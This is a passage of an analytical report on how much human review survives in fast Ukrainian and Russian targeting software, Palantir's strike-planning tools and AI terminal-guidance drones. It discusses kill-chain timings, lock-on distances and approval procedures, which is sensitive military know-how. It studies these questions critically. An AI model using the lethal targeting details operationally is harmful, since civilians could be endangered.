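The old figures of 72 hours and 20 minutes differ by a factor of more than 200, but they may describe the same army, since Myronenko gave an upper limit and the Khartiia officer a lower one. A battery with its own drone could perhaps fire after 20 minutes, while a brigade that needed another formation's weapon waited for days. Dividing the 72 hours by the three minutes compares the slowest part of one process with the fastest run of another.

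Claims like these are older than Target Hub. In 2022, press reports credited GIS Arta, a Ukrainian program that matches targets with the best-placed guns, with cutting the time to strike from about 20 minutes to one, and also called it "Uber for artillery". Kropyva's supporters likewise claimed a time of about a minute for an unplanned target. Much of Kropyva's saving came from doing the gun crew's arithmetic, which nobody would want to slow down again. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) reports that Russian units in Donbas in 2014 and 2015 routinely completed their kill chains within minutes, even without Delta.

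None of the figures show how long an officer spends on the decision itself. In the Khartiia example, if the gun crew needed two minutes to aim and load, the officer would have one to three minutes to read the report and approve it. That can be plenty of time when the target is a howitzer that two crews have watched all morning, but it is very little when the target is a house with a car outside.

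### What the removed steps did

The 8th Corps said the old wait was for "we coordinate the papers". If that's accurate, the steps Target Hub removed never protected anyone. Euromaidan Press links the delay to a Soviet habit of top-down command, and military insiders have told the outlet that junior officers fear punishment for going against a superior. In such a culture, an officer may pass a report up to cover himself, and his superior may do the same.

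A slow approval can also be a bad check. A headquarters that approves a strike three days after the report has approved an attack on a place where the target used to be. It may have had only the written report, which held less information than the scout had. Such a review was also nominal, because the approving officer lacked the information to reject a wrong target. An officer who opens a Delta record with an image and a source may know more after two minutes than an earlier officer did after two days.

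In the equivalent American process, as Andreasen describes it, an intelligence section validates the report, a headquarters sets its priority and another cell assigns the weapon. The last two steps are there to use weapons efficiently. Validation checks whether the report is true, and a faster process still has to do that check at some other point. In his Ukrainian example, the operator does it when reviewing the software's cue, before publishing the object.

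A Ukrainian fighter complained to the Wall Street Journal that information on targets from human sources took at least two days of centralised review and might be stale by the end, according to NDTV's *How Ukraine's Satellite Intelligence Move Is Saving Money, Time, Lives*. Informants' reports probably need that review more than any other kind, because an informant can be mistaken about a building, hold a grudge against its owner or work for the other side, and there is no video to check the report against. The fighter's complaint therefore suggests that some of the old delay was time spent examining evidence.

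In one case, a unit wanted to attack a building that was probably a meeting point, but trees hid much of it from a reconnaissance drone. Commercial satellite sensors revealed the metal frames of armoured vehicles, and the unit sent a drone to attack the building. NDTV reports that such images cut the time to find and strike a target by almost 90 percent. If the account is right, the images made the process faster and gave the unit better evidence than an informant's word. But the account comes from people who use or sell the product, and they don't mention whether anyone checked for civilians inside.

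Delta's developers treated analysis as a separate step. CSIS reported earlier in the system's development that they were writing software to coordinate the whole cycle for each target, from reconnaissance through analysis and clarification of the data to the attack and confirmation. Target Hub may be part of that plan, though the ministry's announcement of the module does not mention clarification.

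Andreasen also points out that the remaining steps can now happen at the same time. While an analyst refines the identification, a strike crew checks whether it has the range and a commander changes the priority. This saves time, but the attack can happen before the analyst has finished checking the target. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to work out that an apparent ammunition truck is a water tanker. In the old sequence, the commander would have had her answer before giving the order. If the steps overlap and a drone arrives in six minutes, it destroys the tanker before she finishes.

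A commander could prevent this by holding the strike until the analyst has finished, at least for vehicles of unknown affiliation. Andreasen describes nothing in Delta that would force the commander to wait. He suggests that the US Army measure the time from detection to a "correct engagement decision". This is a better measure than any of the published figures, because a unit could not improve its score by approving the wrong target quickly.

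Most of the three days cut from the process were probably waiting time, and little is lost by ending the slow approval of stale reports. But the old route required someone outside the unit to agree, and it is hard to find out how much that check was worth. Measuring it would require a sample of the old reports and headquarters' reasons for rejecting them, and neither the ministry nor the corps has published such data. If headquarters rejected one in twenty because the target was doubtful, Target Hub's users need another way to catch those.

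Mission Control replaced forms 5.31 and 5.32, which units used for reporting, according to *Over 6,600 enemy targets hit daily in DELTA combat system*. Units can give up such forms and still require an officer to approve every attack, so their disappearance isn't in itself evidence that this approval has ended.

### Rules of engagement, protected sites and legal advice

Rules of engagement set out when and against whom soldiers may use force. Armies usually keep them secret, and Andreasen mentions that commanders set restrictions but doesn't say what they are. A restriction could forbid artillery fire within a certain distance of an occupied village, or require two independent sources before an attack on a building. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the Ukrainian rules contain such restrictions.

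Many armies also keep a no-strike list, a register of hospitals, schools, dams and other sites that their forces must not attack. Delta would be a good place for one, since users already filter its map by layers, and the software could warn an officer who selects a target beside a clinic. The ministry and the 8th Corps don't mention such a list or warning in their public descriptions of Target Hub, and Andreasen doesn't either, though Ukrainian units may keep a list in Delta or on paper.

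The same descriptions don't mention lawyers. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders at the appropriate level. It doesn't require a lawyer to approve each strike, and no army could provide one for every drone. Lawyers tend to work at larger headquarters, so moving decisions down to battalions and companies moves them away from lawyers. Lawyers can still write the restrictions and train the officers who apply them. Neither Andreasen nor the ministry says whether a Ukrainian company commander can reach a lawyer on the secure chat during an operation.

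The weapon also changes what the approval has to achieve. A drone pilot with a working camera can check the target again just before impact and may be able to break off. A shell can't be recalled once fired, and the gun crew never sees the target, so the approving officer and the observer must do all the checking. Many artillery strikes also need several rounds, with corrections between them, which lets the observer call off the fire after the first explosion but not before it.

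Aircraft bombs are the least documented case on the Ukrainian side. CSIS reports a demonstration that Delta can exchange data through Link 16, the NATO protocol that F-16 fighters use, so it is technically possible to share a target with a pilot's system. This doesn't establish who approves a bomb, how a brigade requests one, or whether the request goes through a legal review. The procedure is probably stricter than for small drones, because bombs are much more destructive and put more bystanders at risk, but this is an inference from how other air forces work.

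### Russian software and Russian approval

On paper, Russian commanders keep the decision to attack. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study based on Russian military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels, finds that Russian doctrine uses AI to interpret sensor data and offer forecasts and recommendations, while people keep authority and responsibility. This is close to the Ukrainian formula, in which AI recommends and a human decides. Neither formula specifies how long the human spends reviewing a target.

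Russia has no single equivalent of Delta. Russian military scholars admitted in early 2025 that their forces were about one and a half to two years behind in such software. An earlier tactical system suffered from unreliable data links and poor integration. In August 2025 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced a new one called Svod, with field trials due that autumn. Ukrainian military sources have told CSIS about Astra-M, which resembles Delta.

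In the meantime, Russian units improvised by sharing drone video and targeting data on Discord, a chat service for gamers. Many continued after Moscow banned it in 2024. An approval given over a voice channel on a foreign company's server leaves little for a military investigator to examine later.

The best-documented Russian tool is Glaz/Groza, which connects drones with artillery. Glaz runs on the drone's remote controller. The pilot places a crosshair on the target and marks it with one click, and the software sends the coordinates to a teammate with a tablet running Groza. Groza calculates how to aim the gun, and a fire direction officer sends the finished mission to the crew. After the first round lands, the pilot marks the point of impact so that Groza can correct the aim. CSIS reports that this cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes.

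This sequence shows no separate approval by a commander. The fire direction officer is the only person between the drone team and the guns, and according to CSIS he receives the range, deflection and elevation. Those numbers help him hit the target but don't identify it. He may also be able to see the video or ask the pilot, and a commander may have authorised the mission beforehand. As described, though, the pilot who clicked on the target is the one who judges it.

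Grau and Bartles write in *The Russian Reconnaissance Fire Complex Comes of Age* that older Russian plans for long-range strikes sent targeting data for analysis to a centre that combined intelligence with fire direction. In practice, according to Anderson (2024) in *Russian Strike Complexes*, a US Army training video, planning and target selection are centralised, but lower levels detect targets and decide to fire, often without analysis. Target selection can be centralised while lower levels decide to fire if headquarters chooses which kinds of target matter and front-line units judge whether a particular object is one of them.

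The US Army's training command (TRADOC, 2024) lists the lack of human analysis as a weakness of Russian targeting because it leaves Russian forces open to deception. It discusses decoys and how American troops could exploit the weakness, and makes no claim about civilians. But forces that mistake a plywood howitzer for a real one might also mistake a farmer's trailer for a rocket launcher. TRADOC also notes that Russia has not fully automated the link between sensors and weapons, although its Strelets computers pass data between them automatically.

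Who approves a Russian strike depends on distance and on who owns the weapon. In the pre-war doctrine that Kaushal and Cranny-Evans summarise, brigades and divisions lead the fight up to 40 kilometres behind the enemy's front line, and corps or armies up to 200 kilometres. A brigade or regiment uses its own guns, and a higher formation can allocate it strikes by aircraft or heavier artillery, according to Red Diamond's *ATP 7-100.1, Russian Tactics* (2025), a US Army publication. Requesting outside support involves a second headquarters, which can object. Sandboxx's *NATO can't ignore the Russian military's faster, more dangerous kill chain* quotes two RUSI researchers who found in 2023 that several drones now directly supported "commanders authorised to apply fires", which should give the officer who decides his own view of the target.

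### What the approving officer can see and refuse

A Ukrainian commander who uses Target Hub can see a good deal by opening the Delta record. But when the ministry introduced the module, it connected only to the map. The links to Vezha's video and the secure chat were still to come, so a commander who wanted the live picture had to open another window. Access could also be an obstacle. CSIS describes permissions that vary with the level of command, and on Delta Tube, another of the system's video tools, the owner of a stream decides who may watch it. When Target Hub passes a task to a neighbouring brigade, the officer there may not have the footage on which the first unit based its judgment, and each may assume that the other has checked.

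Target Hub is fast, but a commander can still wait for more information about a parked howitzer, and Andreasen describes no countdown in the software. The pressure to decide quickly comes from the situation. A Ukrainian officer who took part in a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025 told Méheut and Konovalova that vehicles kept appearing in Delta, each of them "just a click away from destruction", in the reporters' words. He compared it to a carnival. In an exercise, the vehicles on the screen belong to the opposing side by design, so clicking quickly does no harm, but it is poor practice for targeting on a road that civilians also use.

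A commander who holds delegated authority should find it easy to refuse a target, since nobody above him has to agree. Refusing is harder for the unit that receives a task. The fear of punishment that insiders described to Euromaidan Press could discourage a drone crew's commander from sending back a target that a higher headquarters assigned. Neither the ministry nor the 8th Corps describes a button or a procedure for declining a task because the target looks wrong.

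They also don't mention a record of such refusals. Delta keeps all its data, so a target that nobody attacked should remain on the map with its history. But units also leave targets alone for reasons such as a lack of drones, bad weather or a more urgent task. Unless the officer who turns down a target can record why, one he judged to be a civilian house looks the same as one that was out of range, and the next commander to open the record may order the strike.

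## Palantir, allied intelligence and long-range strikes

Planners of a strike on a refinery 1,500 kilometres inside Russia rely on satellite images, intercepted communications, agents' reports and the results of earlier raids, whereas a commander at the front who has doubts about a house can send a drone for another look. An American company wrote some of the planners' software, and allied governments have supplied some of their intelligence. Part of the checking therefore happens far from the crew that launches the weapon, and some of it has taken place outside Ukraine.

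### What commercial analytics add

Palantir, an American company founded in 2003, sells software that combines data from systems that don't normally connect. Its best-known military product, Gotham, takes in data from satellites, radar and other sensors and looks for links between events, objects and people, according to The Insider's *General AI*. It might connect a satellite image of a warehouse with a video of trucks leaving it and a report about a delivery. Delta's users do something similar with sightings along the front, but over shorter distances and periods.

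Palantir runs the Maven Smart System for the US military. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. The software finds a possible target in satellite or drone images and draws a yellow box around it. When a user selects the box, the software ranks the available weapons, taking account of time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then picks a weapon and orders the strike without leaving the program.

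Such software could improve human checks. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If a program collects the data, a reviewer could have much longer for each target, depending on how many more targets the commander then expects.

The harm from an officer's mistake also depends on what the software proposes. Accepting a bad route usually means losing a drone, but accepting a bad target may kill people who should never have been listed as targets. News reports about Palantir in Ukraine often call both route planning and target selection "targeting".

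### From Karp's visit to PRISMA

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, met President Volodymyr Zelensky in Kyiv in June 2022 and offered him the company's software. Palantir now has a small team there that adapts its products to the needs of the front. The Ukrainian military uses one of them, MetaConstellation, to combine data from different satellites and quickly get pictures of a chosen area. According to The Insider, Time magazine reported in early 2024 that the military had begun using Palantir's software to analyse intelligence and plan operations. The economy ministry also uses a Palantir platform to decide which land to clear of mines first.

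In January 2026 Ukraine opened Brave1 Dataroom, a platform built with Palantir where Ukrainian companies train AI models on combat data, mainly to detect and intercept drones. Karp met Zelensky again on 12 May, and Defence Minister Fedorov named target detection and mission planning among Ukraine's priorities. On 31 May CNN broadcast pictures of PRISMA, the Palantir software that Ukrainian military intelligence (HUR) uses to plan long-range drone strikes.

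Karp has claimed that Palantir is responsible for "most of the targeting in Ukraine". *Palantir’s AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*, an interview published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, repeats that claim but also quotes a later, more modest one. Karp said of Ukraine's targeting system that "Parts of that system are us" and that Ukrainians had built a large part of it. He had a commercial interest in making both statements, but the second fits the evidence better.

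CNN's pictures show one HUR unit using Palantir's software. Fedorov has confirmed that Palantir systems help to analyse and plan strikes deep inside Russia, but he has not directly said that Ukraine uses Gotham. A demonstration video on Palantir's website briefly shows a Ukrainian battlefield, but The Insider could not tell whether this was real use or an illustration. Units along the front mainly use Delta, which Ukrainians built.

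Long-range strikes alone would fall far short of "most", by a rough calculation. *‘This War Has Now Reached Your Homes’* (Naber, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Ukraine was launching 200 to 300 drones a night at targets in Russia, a rate of 73,000 to 110,000 a year. Delta logged 820,000 engagement reports in a year, so even if HUR and others had planned every long-range flight with Palantir and every drone had hit something, the total would equal about a tenth of the strikes in Delta. The real share must be smaller, because Russia intercepts most of these drones and many are decoys. Ukraine also launched fewer earlier in the year. PBS's *As Russia pounds Ukrainian cities, Kyiv tries to turn the tide* reports that long-range strikes into Russia have tripled since last autumn.

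Karp may have been thinking of 2022, when satellite images mattered more and Ukraine had far fewer drones, or he may have been giving more weight to valuable targets. Nobody has published a count of strikes broken down by the targeting software used.

Zelensky said in June 2026 that long-range drones had struck more than 356,000 Russian targets in a year, according to Michigan Public's *Inside a secretive Ukrainian team launching deep drone strikes at Russia* (2026). That is about 975 a day, more than three times the number of drones Naber reports Ukraine launching each night. The figure presumably includes drones with a much shorter range, so it doesn't help much in measuring long-range strikes.

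### The command post that CNN filmed

CNN journalists visited a HUR unit whose commander uses the callsign Vector. Its screens showed live maps, flight paths and data processed by AI. According to Khomenko's *Inside Ukraine’s Palantir-Powered AI War Room Guiding Drone Strikes Deep Into Russia*, PRISMA uses data on where Russian forces shot down earlier drones, their radar coverage, their air defence activity and the routes of previous waves to find possible gaps in the defences and calculate new routes. Operators can also change flight plans while the drones are in the air.

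Larger raids help the method, because planners learn something about the defences from every drone the Russians shoot down. Vector sends hundreds of decoys, according to prm.ua's *Deep Inside Russia* (2026). Some are empty, some carry a small charge, and a jet-powered type looks like a missile on Russian radar. Decoys that draw fire presumably add to PRISMA's data too.

Some retellings made the software sound more independent than it is. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's intelligence uses Palantir AI to strike deep behind Russian lines* (2026) opens with the claim that Palantir's AI "controls thousands of drones simultaneously", but Vector said the software lets his people work with thousands of drones. According to Panasyuk in *The Ukrainian Armed Forces are deploying swarms of drones*, Ukraine planned to launch about 200 drones on the night of the filming.

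Vector may not have been talking about PRISMA. In prm.ua's translation he credits "our own software", and in Panasyuk's he refers to "this software". If prm.ua is right, a Ukrainian program may run the drones while PRISMA does the analysis. The Insider notes that nobody in the video says the name PRISMA, and that it appears only in the corner of some maps in the background.

In all these accounts, the software is used to plan how to reach a target. Vector plans the raid and his operators adjust it. He presumably also sets the launch times and the mix of decoys and armed drones. The accounts list the kinds of targets Ukraine attacks, such as refineries, explosives plants and sites where Russia builds or launches missiles and drones. But Khomenko, prm.ua and Panasyuk don't mention who chose the targets, what evidence supported each one or who gave the final approval. Naber, who watched Vector's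 unit prepare for a night's launches in June, also gives only categories, namely military installations and oil facilities. A strike on a refinery near Moscow has political consequences, so someone well above a unit commander probably approves the list, but this is a guess based on how other armies handle strategic targets.

The launch crew cannot verify a target such as a refinery from the field, so someone else has to finish the check before the drones reach the launch site. Michigan Public describes a crew from a different unit, the First Separate Center of Unmanned Systems, in a field in eastern Ukraine. One soldier rests a laptop on a drone and checks flight plans and other logistics. The commander compares the set-up, which used to take half a day, to a Formula 1 pit stop. The crew launches at least ten drones in about two hours and leaves quickly because the Russians are looking for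 it.

### When the doubt is about the law

A refinery is usually easy to identify, but judging whether it is a lawful target is harder, and software can't settle that. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A refinery that supplies the army with fuel meets this test, and RBC-Ukraine reports that the Saratov refinery, which Ukraine hit at the end of May 2026, does so.

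Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's unmanned forces, made the broader claim to Wojazer and Savilov (2026), in *‘Fight relentlessly’*, that the "sources of funding" for Putin's war have become legitimate and priority targets. The United States accepts that objects which sustain a war economy can be military objectives. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many legal scholars reject that reading, because almost any profitable business pays taxes to a state at war. An oil terminal used only for exports would be a lawful target on Brovdi's view but a doubtful one on theirs.

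Commanders probably decide this question for a whole class of targets at once. If they get it wrong, planners can carefully confirm that each target on the list is an oil terminal and still repeat the mistake every time.

### One approval between sensor and weapon

Rozouvan reports in *Special Report* that parts of Palantir's platform can also run so that a human operator approves a target and the system then completes the link from sensor to weapon. Her account draws on conversations with the company's representatives in May 2026. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on with a phone or tablet. In another example, the software sent a Link 16 message to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot had only to release the missile. Releasing the missile would be a second human decision, but whether it was a second check would depend on what the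 pilot could see of the target.

These are the company's descriptions of what its product can do, not evidence of how HUR has set up PRISMA. Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, told Rozouvan that a human stays in the loop but that the system can adapt "to the extent that it [the military] wants to automate targeting", within the law. On this view, an army that removes a check is responsible for removing it. Scully has a point, because the legal duty to verify does not pass to the vendor, and few Ukrainians would want a foreign company to choose what they may hit.

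Critics answer that the vendor has already shaped the review by the time the customer chooses its settings, because the vendor's designers decide what an officer sees first, how much work it takes to reject a target and which numbers reach the commander. The wider complaint, as UNITED24 Media describes it, is that Palantir works too close to government power and that the public understands too little about its tools.

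According to Palantir's product sheet *Target Workbench* (2023), customers of its target management tool can set the approvals that a sensitive target needs. The tool also lists every change to a target, warns when intelligence is getting old and can work with a no-strike list. An army that used all of this would have safeguards that the public descriptions of Target Hub don't mention. But the sheet also advertises a shorter total time to a decision, and AI that brings out "key supporting intelligence". An officer who reads that intelligence has not necessarily seen the evidence against striking the target. Apart from the age warnings and the no-strike list, the sheet describes no feature that would look for such evidence.

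Faster software also changes how many people look at each target. CSIS reports that in American exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff. In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Planners had probably prepared many of these targets in advance, so that average doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing each one. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but it supports this with figures for output, not errors.

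Company staff can also be closer to the fighting than the word "vendor" implies. Palantir's people in Kyiv adapt the software to front-line needs. *'This is where democracy beats totalitarianism'*, a press report about a Ukrainian strike battalion, mentions that representatives of the start-up that makes the battalion's drones take part in operations. An engineer who adjusts a program between raids may decide whether a warning fills the screen or appears as a small icon, and may not think of this as a targeting decision.

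Karp told UNITED24 Media that humans should be able "up to the last moment to pull the plug". HUR's operators can probably do this, since they can change a drone's route in flight. But an operator needs a reason to stop a strike at the last moment, and gets one only if the software shows it or somebody calls. HUR is responsible for every target it attacks. Palantir should answer for its default settings, for what it tells customers about errors and for whether its software makes refusing a target as easy as approving one.

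### "Points of interest" from Wiesbaden

Ukraine's allies have supplied it with targets as well as software. In March 2025 The New York Times published Adam Entous's investigation of Task Force Dragon, an operation that the United States ran from its army garrison in Wiesbaden, Germany. Deccan Herald's *Key takeaways from United States' secret military partnership with Ukraine* carries the newspaper's summary. Each morning American and Ukrainian officers chose which Russian units, equipment or infrastructure to prioritize. American and allied intelligence officers then searched satellite images, radio emissions and intercepted communications for Russian positions, and the task force gave the coordinates to the Ukrainians. Officials called the targets "points of interest" because they feared that "targets" would be too provocative.

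The Spectator's *America's involvement in Ukraine is finally being revealed* reports that a Ukrainian team of 20 intelligence officers, planners and communicators was also in the building.

*Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, takes its description of the Wiesbaden centre from the Times, so it doesn't independently confirm the newspaper's account. But it uses other press reports to reconstruct the rules on what the Americans could share. In early March 2022 intelligence reached Ukraine through a secure portal 30 minutes to an hour after American agencies received it. Before release, reviewers had to remove anything that would reveal sensitive sources and methods. In April the administration allowed intelligence sharing for attacks on Russian forces in occupied Donbas and Crimea. It still refused to help with targets on Russian territory or to give the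 locations of the most senior Russian leaders. Ukraine had to use its own intelligence to attack those.

Outside analysts checked whether Russian forces were at the location, using better sensors than Ukraine had. Reviewers checked whether Washington's rules allowed them to pass the information on. Those rules protected American sources and were meant to keep the United States out of the war. They did not concern civilians near the target, though American officers may have routinely checked for them.

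Protecting the sources could weaken the next check, which was the Ukrainian commander's. A commander who received coordinates without the intercept or image behind them had little basis for questioning them, and he would see less of the evidence when the source was more secret. The Ukrainian team in Wiesbaden could have made up for this by sitting with the analysts and asking them questions.

The Ukrainians decided whether to fire, but Jones writes that the American military and intelligence services became part of the Ukrainian kill chain. They could not always control how Ukraine used what they supplied, and Ukraine might use it to break international law. In the terms of Article 57, an analyst who finds a Russian headquarters and sends its coordinates to an army that will shell it comes close to planning an attack, whatever the coordinates are called. The United States has not ratified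 the protocol, but a state that knowingly helps another violate the law of war can be responsible for that help.

### Hours for a refinery, seconds for a truck

Because of the delay in the portal, the coordinates of points of interest suited targets that stay in place for at least several hours, such as headquarters and depots. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 20 to 40 kilometres in 30 to 60 minutes.

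Planners of a strike on a fixed site have hours or days to compare images from different dates, find out whether a plant is running and learn where the night shift works. Shchyhol, one of the first officials to supply the army with drones, told the Kyiv Independent that the growing reach of Ukraine's strikes, up to 3,000 kilometres, owed more to intelligence than to engineering.

The human check on a strike against a moving truck may last only a few seconds. The Hornet, a mid-range drone from a company that former Google head Eric Schmidt founded, compares its camera picture with reference images in flight. According to The Insider, it searches for details such as black military licence plates, vehicle tracks and painted V and Z signs. It then lists targets in order of priority, and the operator only has to confirm one. If it loses contact, it can select a target by itself. It locks on from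 about 300 to 500 metres, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 11 to 18 seconds.

The operator has the advantage of seeing a current picture. A wrong strike on a truck would usually come from misreading that picture, for instance by mistaking a civilian truck for an army one, or from missing a car that pulls alongside. The mistake affects one attack, and a second observer or ten more seconds of watching might prevent it.

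Mistakes about fixed targets more often come from old or wrong information, and extra time doesn't always help. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency. Officials checked the target against databases of protected sites, but these still listed the embassy at its former address, so extra reviewers relying on them would not have caught the mistake.

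Targeting information can also go out of date while the drone is flying. Boosters bring HUR's drones to 190 kilometres an hour within seconds of launch, according to prm.ua. If they cruise at about that speed, they take about eight hours to reach a target 1,500 kilometres away, and longer if they detour around air defences. By then, a maintenance crew may have arrived at a refinery, or a passenger train on the line beside it, since the last satellite image.

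Many of the drones never reach their targets, and one that the Russians shoot down with its warhead on board may explode where it falls. A wave of nearly 600 drones in May 2026 killed four people, Wojazer and Savilov report. The route therefore affects civilians as well as the raid's success. The PRISMA inputs that Khomenko and RBC-Ukraine list all concern Russian defences and earlier flights, not where people live. Planners could still keep the routes away from towns by hand.

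### Who could turn down a long-range target

Long-range planners should have the best answers to the first two of the four questions. An intelligence officer who proposes striking an explosives plant can look at satellite images, intercepts and earlier damage, and usually has days to do it. Even with 200 drones a night, there may be few separate targets, because a raid sends many drones to each site. But the people who approve the strike may not see this evidence. Vector's screens showed routes and air defences, and the launch crew had a flight plan.

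If records of refusals exist anywhere, they should exist here, because Target Workbench can log every change to a target and Wiesbaden's staff presumably recorded what they passed on and what they withheld. HUR and Palantir have not published how many proposed targets planners rejected, or why.

The ability to refuse is clearest at Wiesbaden, where the Americans could withhold a location and the Ukrainians could decide not to fire. An American refusal didn't protect a site, because Ukraine could still find it by other means. At HUR, Vector can presumably postpone a raid if PRISMA finds no usable gap in the air defences. None of the journalists who visited his unit reports whether he could also reject a target he thought was the wrong one.

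## The pilot's decision and software that finishes the attack

A pilot flying a small attack drone at the front can reject a target by steering away from it. Only he and whoever sits beside him can watch the target as the drone approaches and still stop the attack. Terminal guidance, software that steers the drone over the last part of its flight to a target the pilot has marked, makes him decide earlier. If the signal fails after he marks the target, he can't change his decision.

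### The last look

The pilot of an FPV drone wears goggles that show the view from its front camera. A navigator often sits beside him and compares the picture with a map, and a second drone may watch from above. As the attack drone nears its target, its camera shows less of the surroundings, but the second drone can still show who is coming down the road. If a car pulls up beside a targeted truck, the crew may see it on either picture, and the pilot can turn away as long as his commands reach the drone.

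Pilots often lose the link to their drone before impact. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with jammers, which CSIS says cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour) needs 10 to 15 seconds to cross that distance. Hills and buildings can also cut the signal as the drone descends. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that only 10 to 15 percent of missions with cheap FPV drones succeed, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50 percent. A pilot who loses the link just before impact can no longer check what the drone hits.

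Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which preserves the pilot's check because he keeps his video feed and controls until impact. The other way to counter jamming is a computer on the drone that can finish the attack without a signal.

### The strike at Borysivka

C. J. Chivers describes an attack of the second kind in The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). He visited manufacturers, test ranges and front-line units over 18 months. A surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses at the edge of Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. Another pilot attacked twice with ordinary drones, but Russian jammers stopped both attacks. A pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober, made the third attempt with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt.

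One of the Bumblebee's cameras showed the eastern side of a building from high above the village. Bober checked the picture, then a digital map, and agreed they had found the target. Lipa flipped a switch and the drone dived by itself. It lost its connection to the crew on the way down and kept going. Video from another drone showed the Bumblebee exploding against an outer wall. It is unclear whether the explosion hurt any Russian soldiers.

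Two people made this check with a live picture and a map, and nothing in the account suggests that they rushed. But they confirmed only that this was the right building. The belief that Russian soldiers were inside came from the earlier surveillance, and Chivers doesn't say how old that sighting was or whether anyone looked again. After the signal failed, the other drone was still filming. If a villager had walked out of the door, its crew could have seen it, but neither they nor Lipa could have turned the Bumblebee away.

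However, the software did not necessarily make the villagers less safe. An ordinary drone that loses its signal can come down anywhere along its path, but the Bumblebee hit the building that two people had chosen.

### Underdog and the time without a sure way to abort

Underdog, from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, is a small module that fits other manufacturers' drones. By the end of 2025 NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 of them to units fighting in the east. The pilot flies the drone most of the way himself. A window on his screen enlarges objects of interest, and when he approves one, the software takes over, a technique called pixel lock.

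Chivers watched a test in western Ukraine in which a pilot named Janusz chased a black SUV with an unarmed drone. Janusz locked on and lifted his hands from the controller, and the drone dived almost to the windshield before he took back control and banked away. He repeated this from a greater height. So a pilot can cancel an Underdog attack very late if the link holds. Chivers notes that the conditions were easy, with daylight, low speeds, no branches or power lines in the way and only one vehicle to follow.

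At one point the drone faced the van Janusz was sitting in, and the cursor showed that the software could lock onto that too. The version of the software that Chivers saw follows what the pilot marks, so it would not have corrected a pilot who mistook his own side's van for a Russian one.

Early Underdog modules could fly a drone through the last 400 metres of an attack without the pilot, and by summer 2025 the fifth version of the software could do so for the last 2,000 metres. At an assumed speed of 20 metres a second, the time during which the pilot may be unable to abort rises from 20 seconds to 100. The pilot can still cancel the attack if the link survives, but pilots who lock onto a target early often do so because they expect to lose the link.

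| Distance at lock | Flight time at 20 m/s | A person on foot could arrive from | A car at 40 km/h could arrive from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 20 seconds | 28 m | 220 m |
| 500 m | 25 seconds | 35 m | 280 m |
| 1,000 m | 50 seconds | 70 m | 560 m |
| 2,000 m | 100 seconds | 140 m | 1,100 m |

The times assume a parked target, and the drone needs longer to catch one that drives away. The 2,000 metres is a maximum, and a pilot with a good signal can lock on later or not at all. Janes reported that Oleksandr Bornyakov, a Ukrainian deputy minister, once gave the typical distance as 500 to 1,000 metres.

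Distance also reduces what the pilot can see when he marks the target. If a camera had a 60-degree field of view and recorded 1,280 columns of pixels, a six-metre truck would cover about 17 columns at 400 metres. At 2,000 metres it would cover three, and a person standing beside it would cover less than one. The enlarged window can't add detail that the camera didn't record. Real drones may have narrower lenses, and the surveillance drone may have a much better camera, but with any given lens the target looks five times smaller at five times the distance.

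Defenders of guidance can point to artillery, since a gun crew can't recall a shell either. The law of war doesn't prohibit weapons that can't be recalled, and a pilot who locks onto a target has usually seen it better than a gun crew has. But a shell lands near where the crew aimed it, while a locked drone will follow a truck from an empty road into a village.

### The tests of September 2026

Ukraine's defence ministry wants many more guided attacks. Its *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports that successful strikes with AI guidance have risen tenfold since the beginning of 2026, but it gives neither total, so the share of such strikes remains unknown. At the end of 2025 Chivers wrote that drones under full human control were far more common and caused most battlefield wounds. That could still be true after a tenfold rise from a small base.

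The announcement concerned tests that the ministry ran with Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. Teams had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven companies passed, and their products were recommended for procurement.

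This is weak evidence that any one module is reliable, because a module that hits only half the time would pass such a test half the time. The published conditions also include no second vehicle, civilian car or instruction to break off. The test shows whether the software reaches the target, which a pilot under jamming needs to know, but not whether he can stop the attack.

The ministry adds that a human still decides, but the translations differ on what the human decides. The English statement refers to the decision "to carry out a strike". In Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, the human decides whether to use "it", apparently the AI. The Ukrainian wording, quoted in LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), refers to the decision on "use" without saying of what. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує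 ціль*, citing Brave1, reports that soldiers will decide on each mission whether to use the guidance function.

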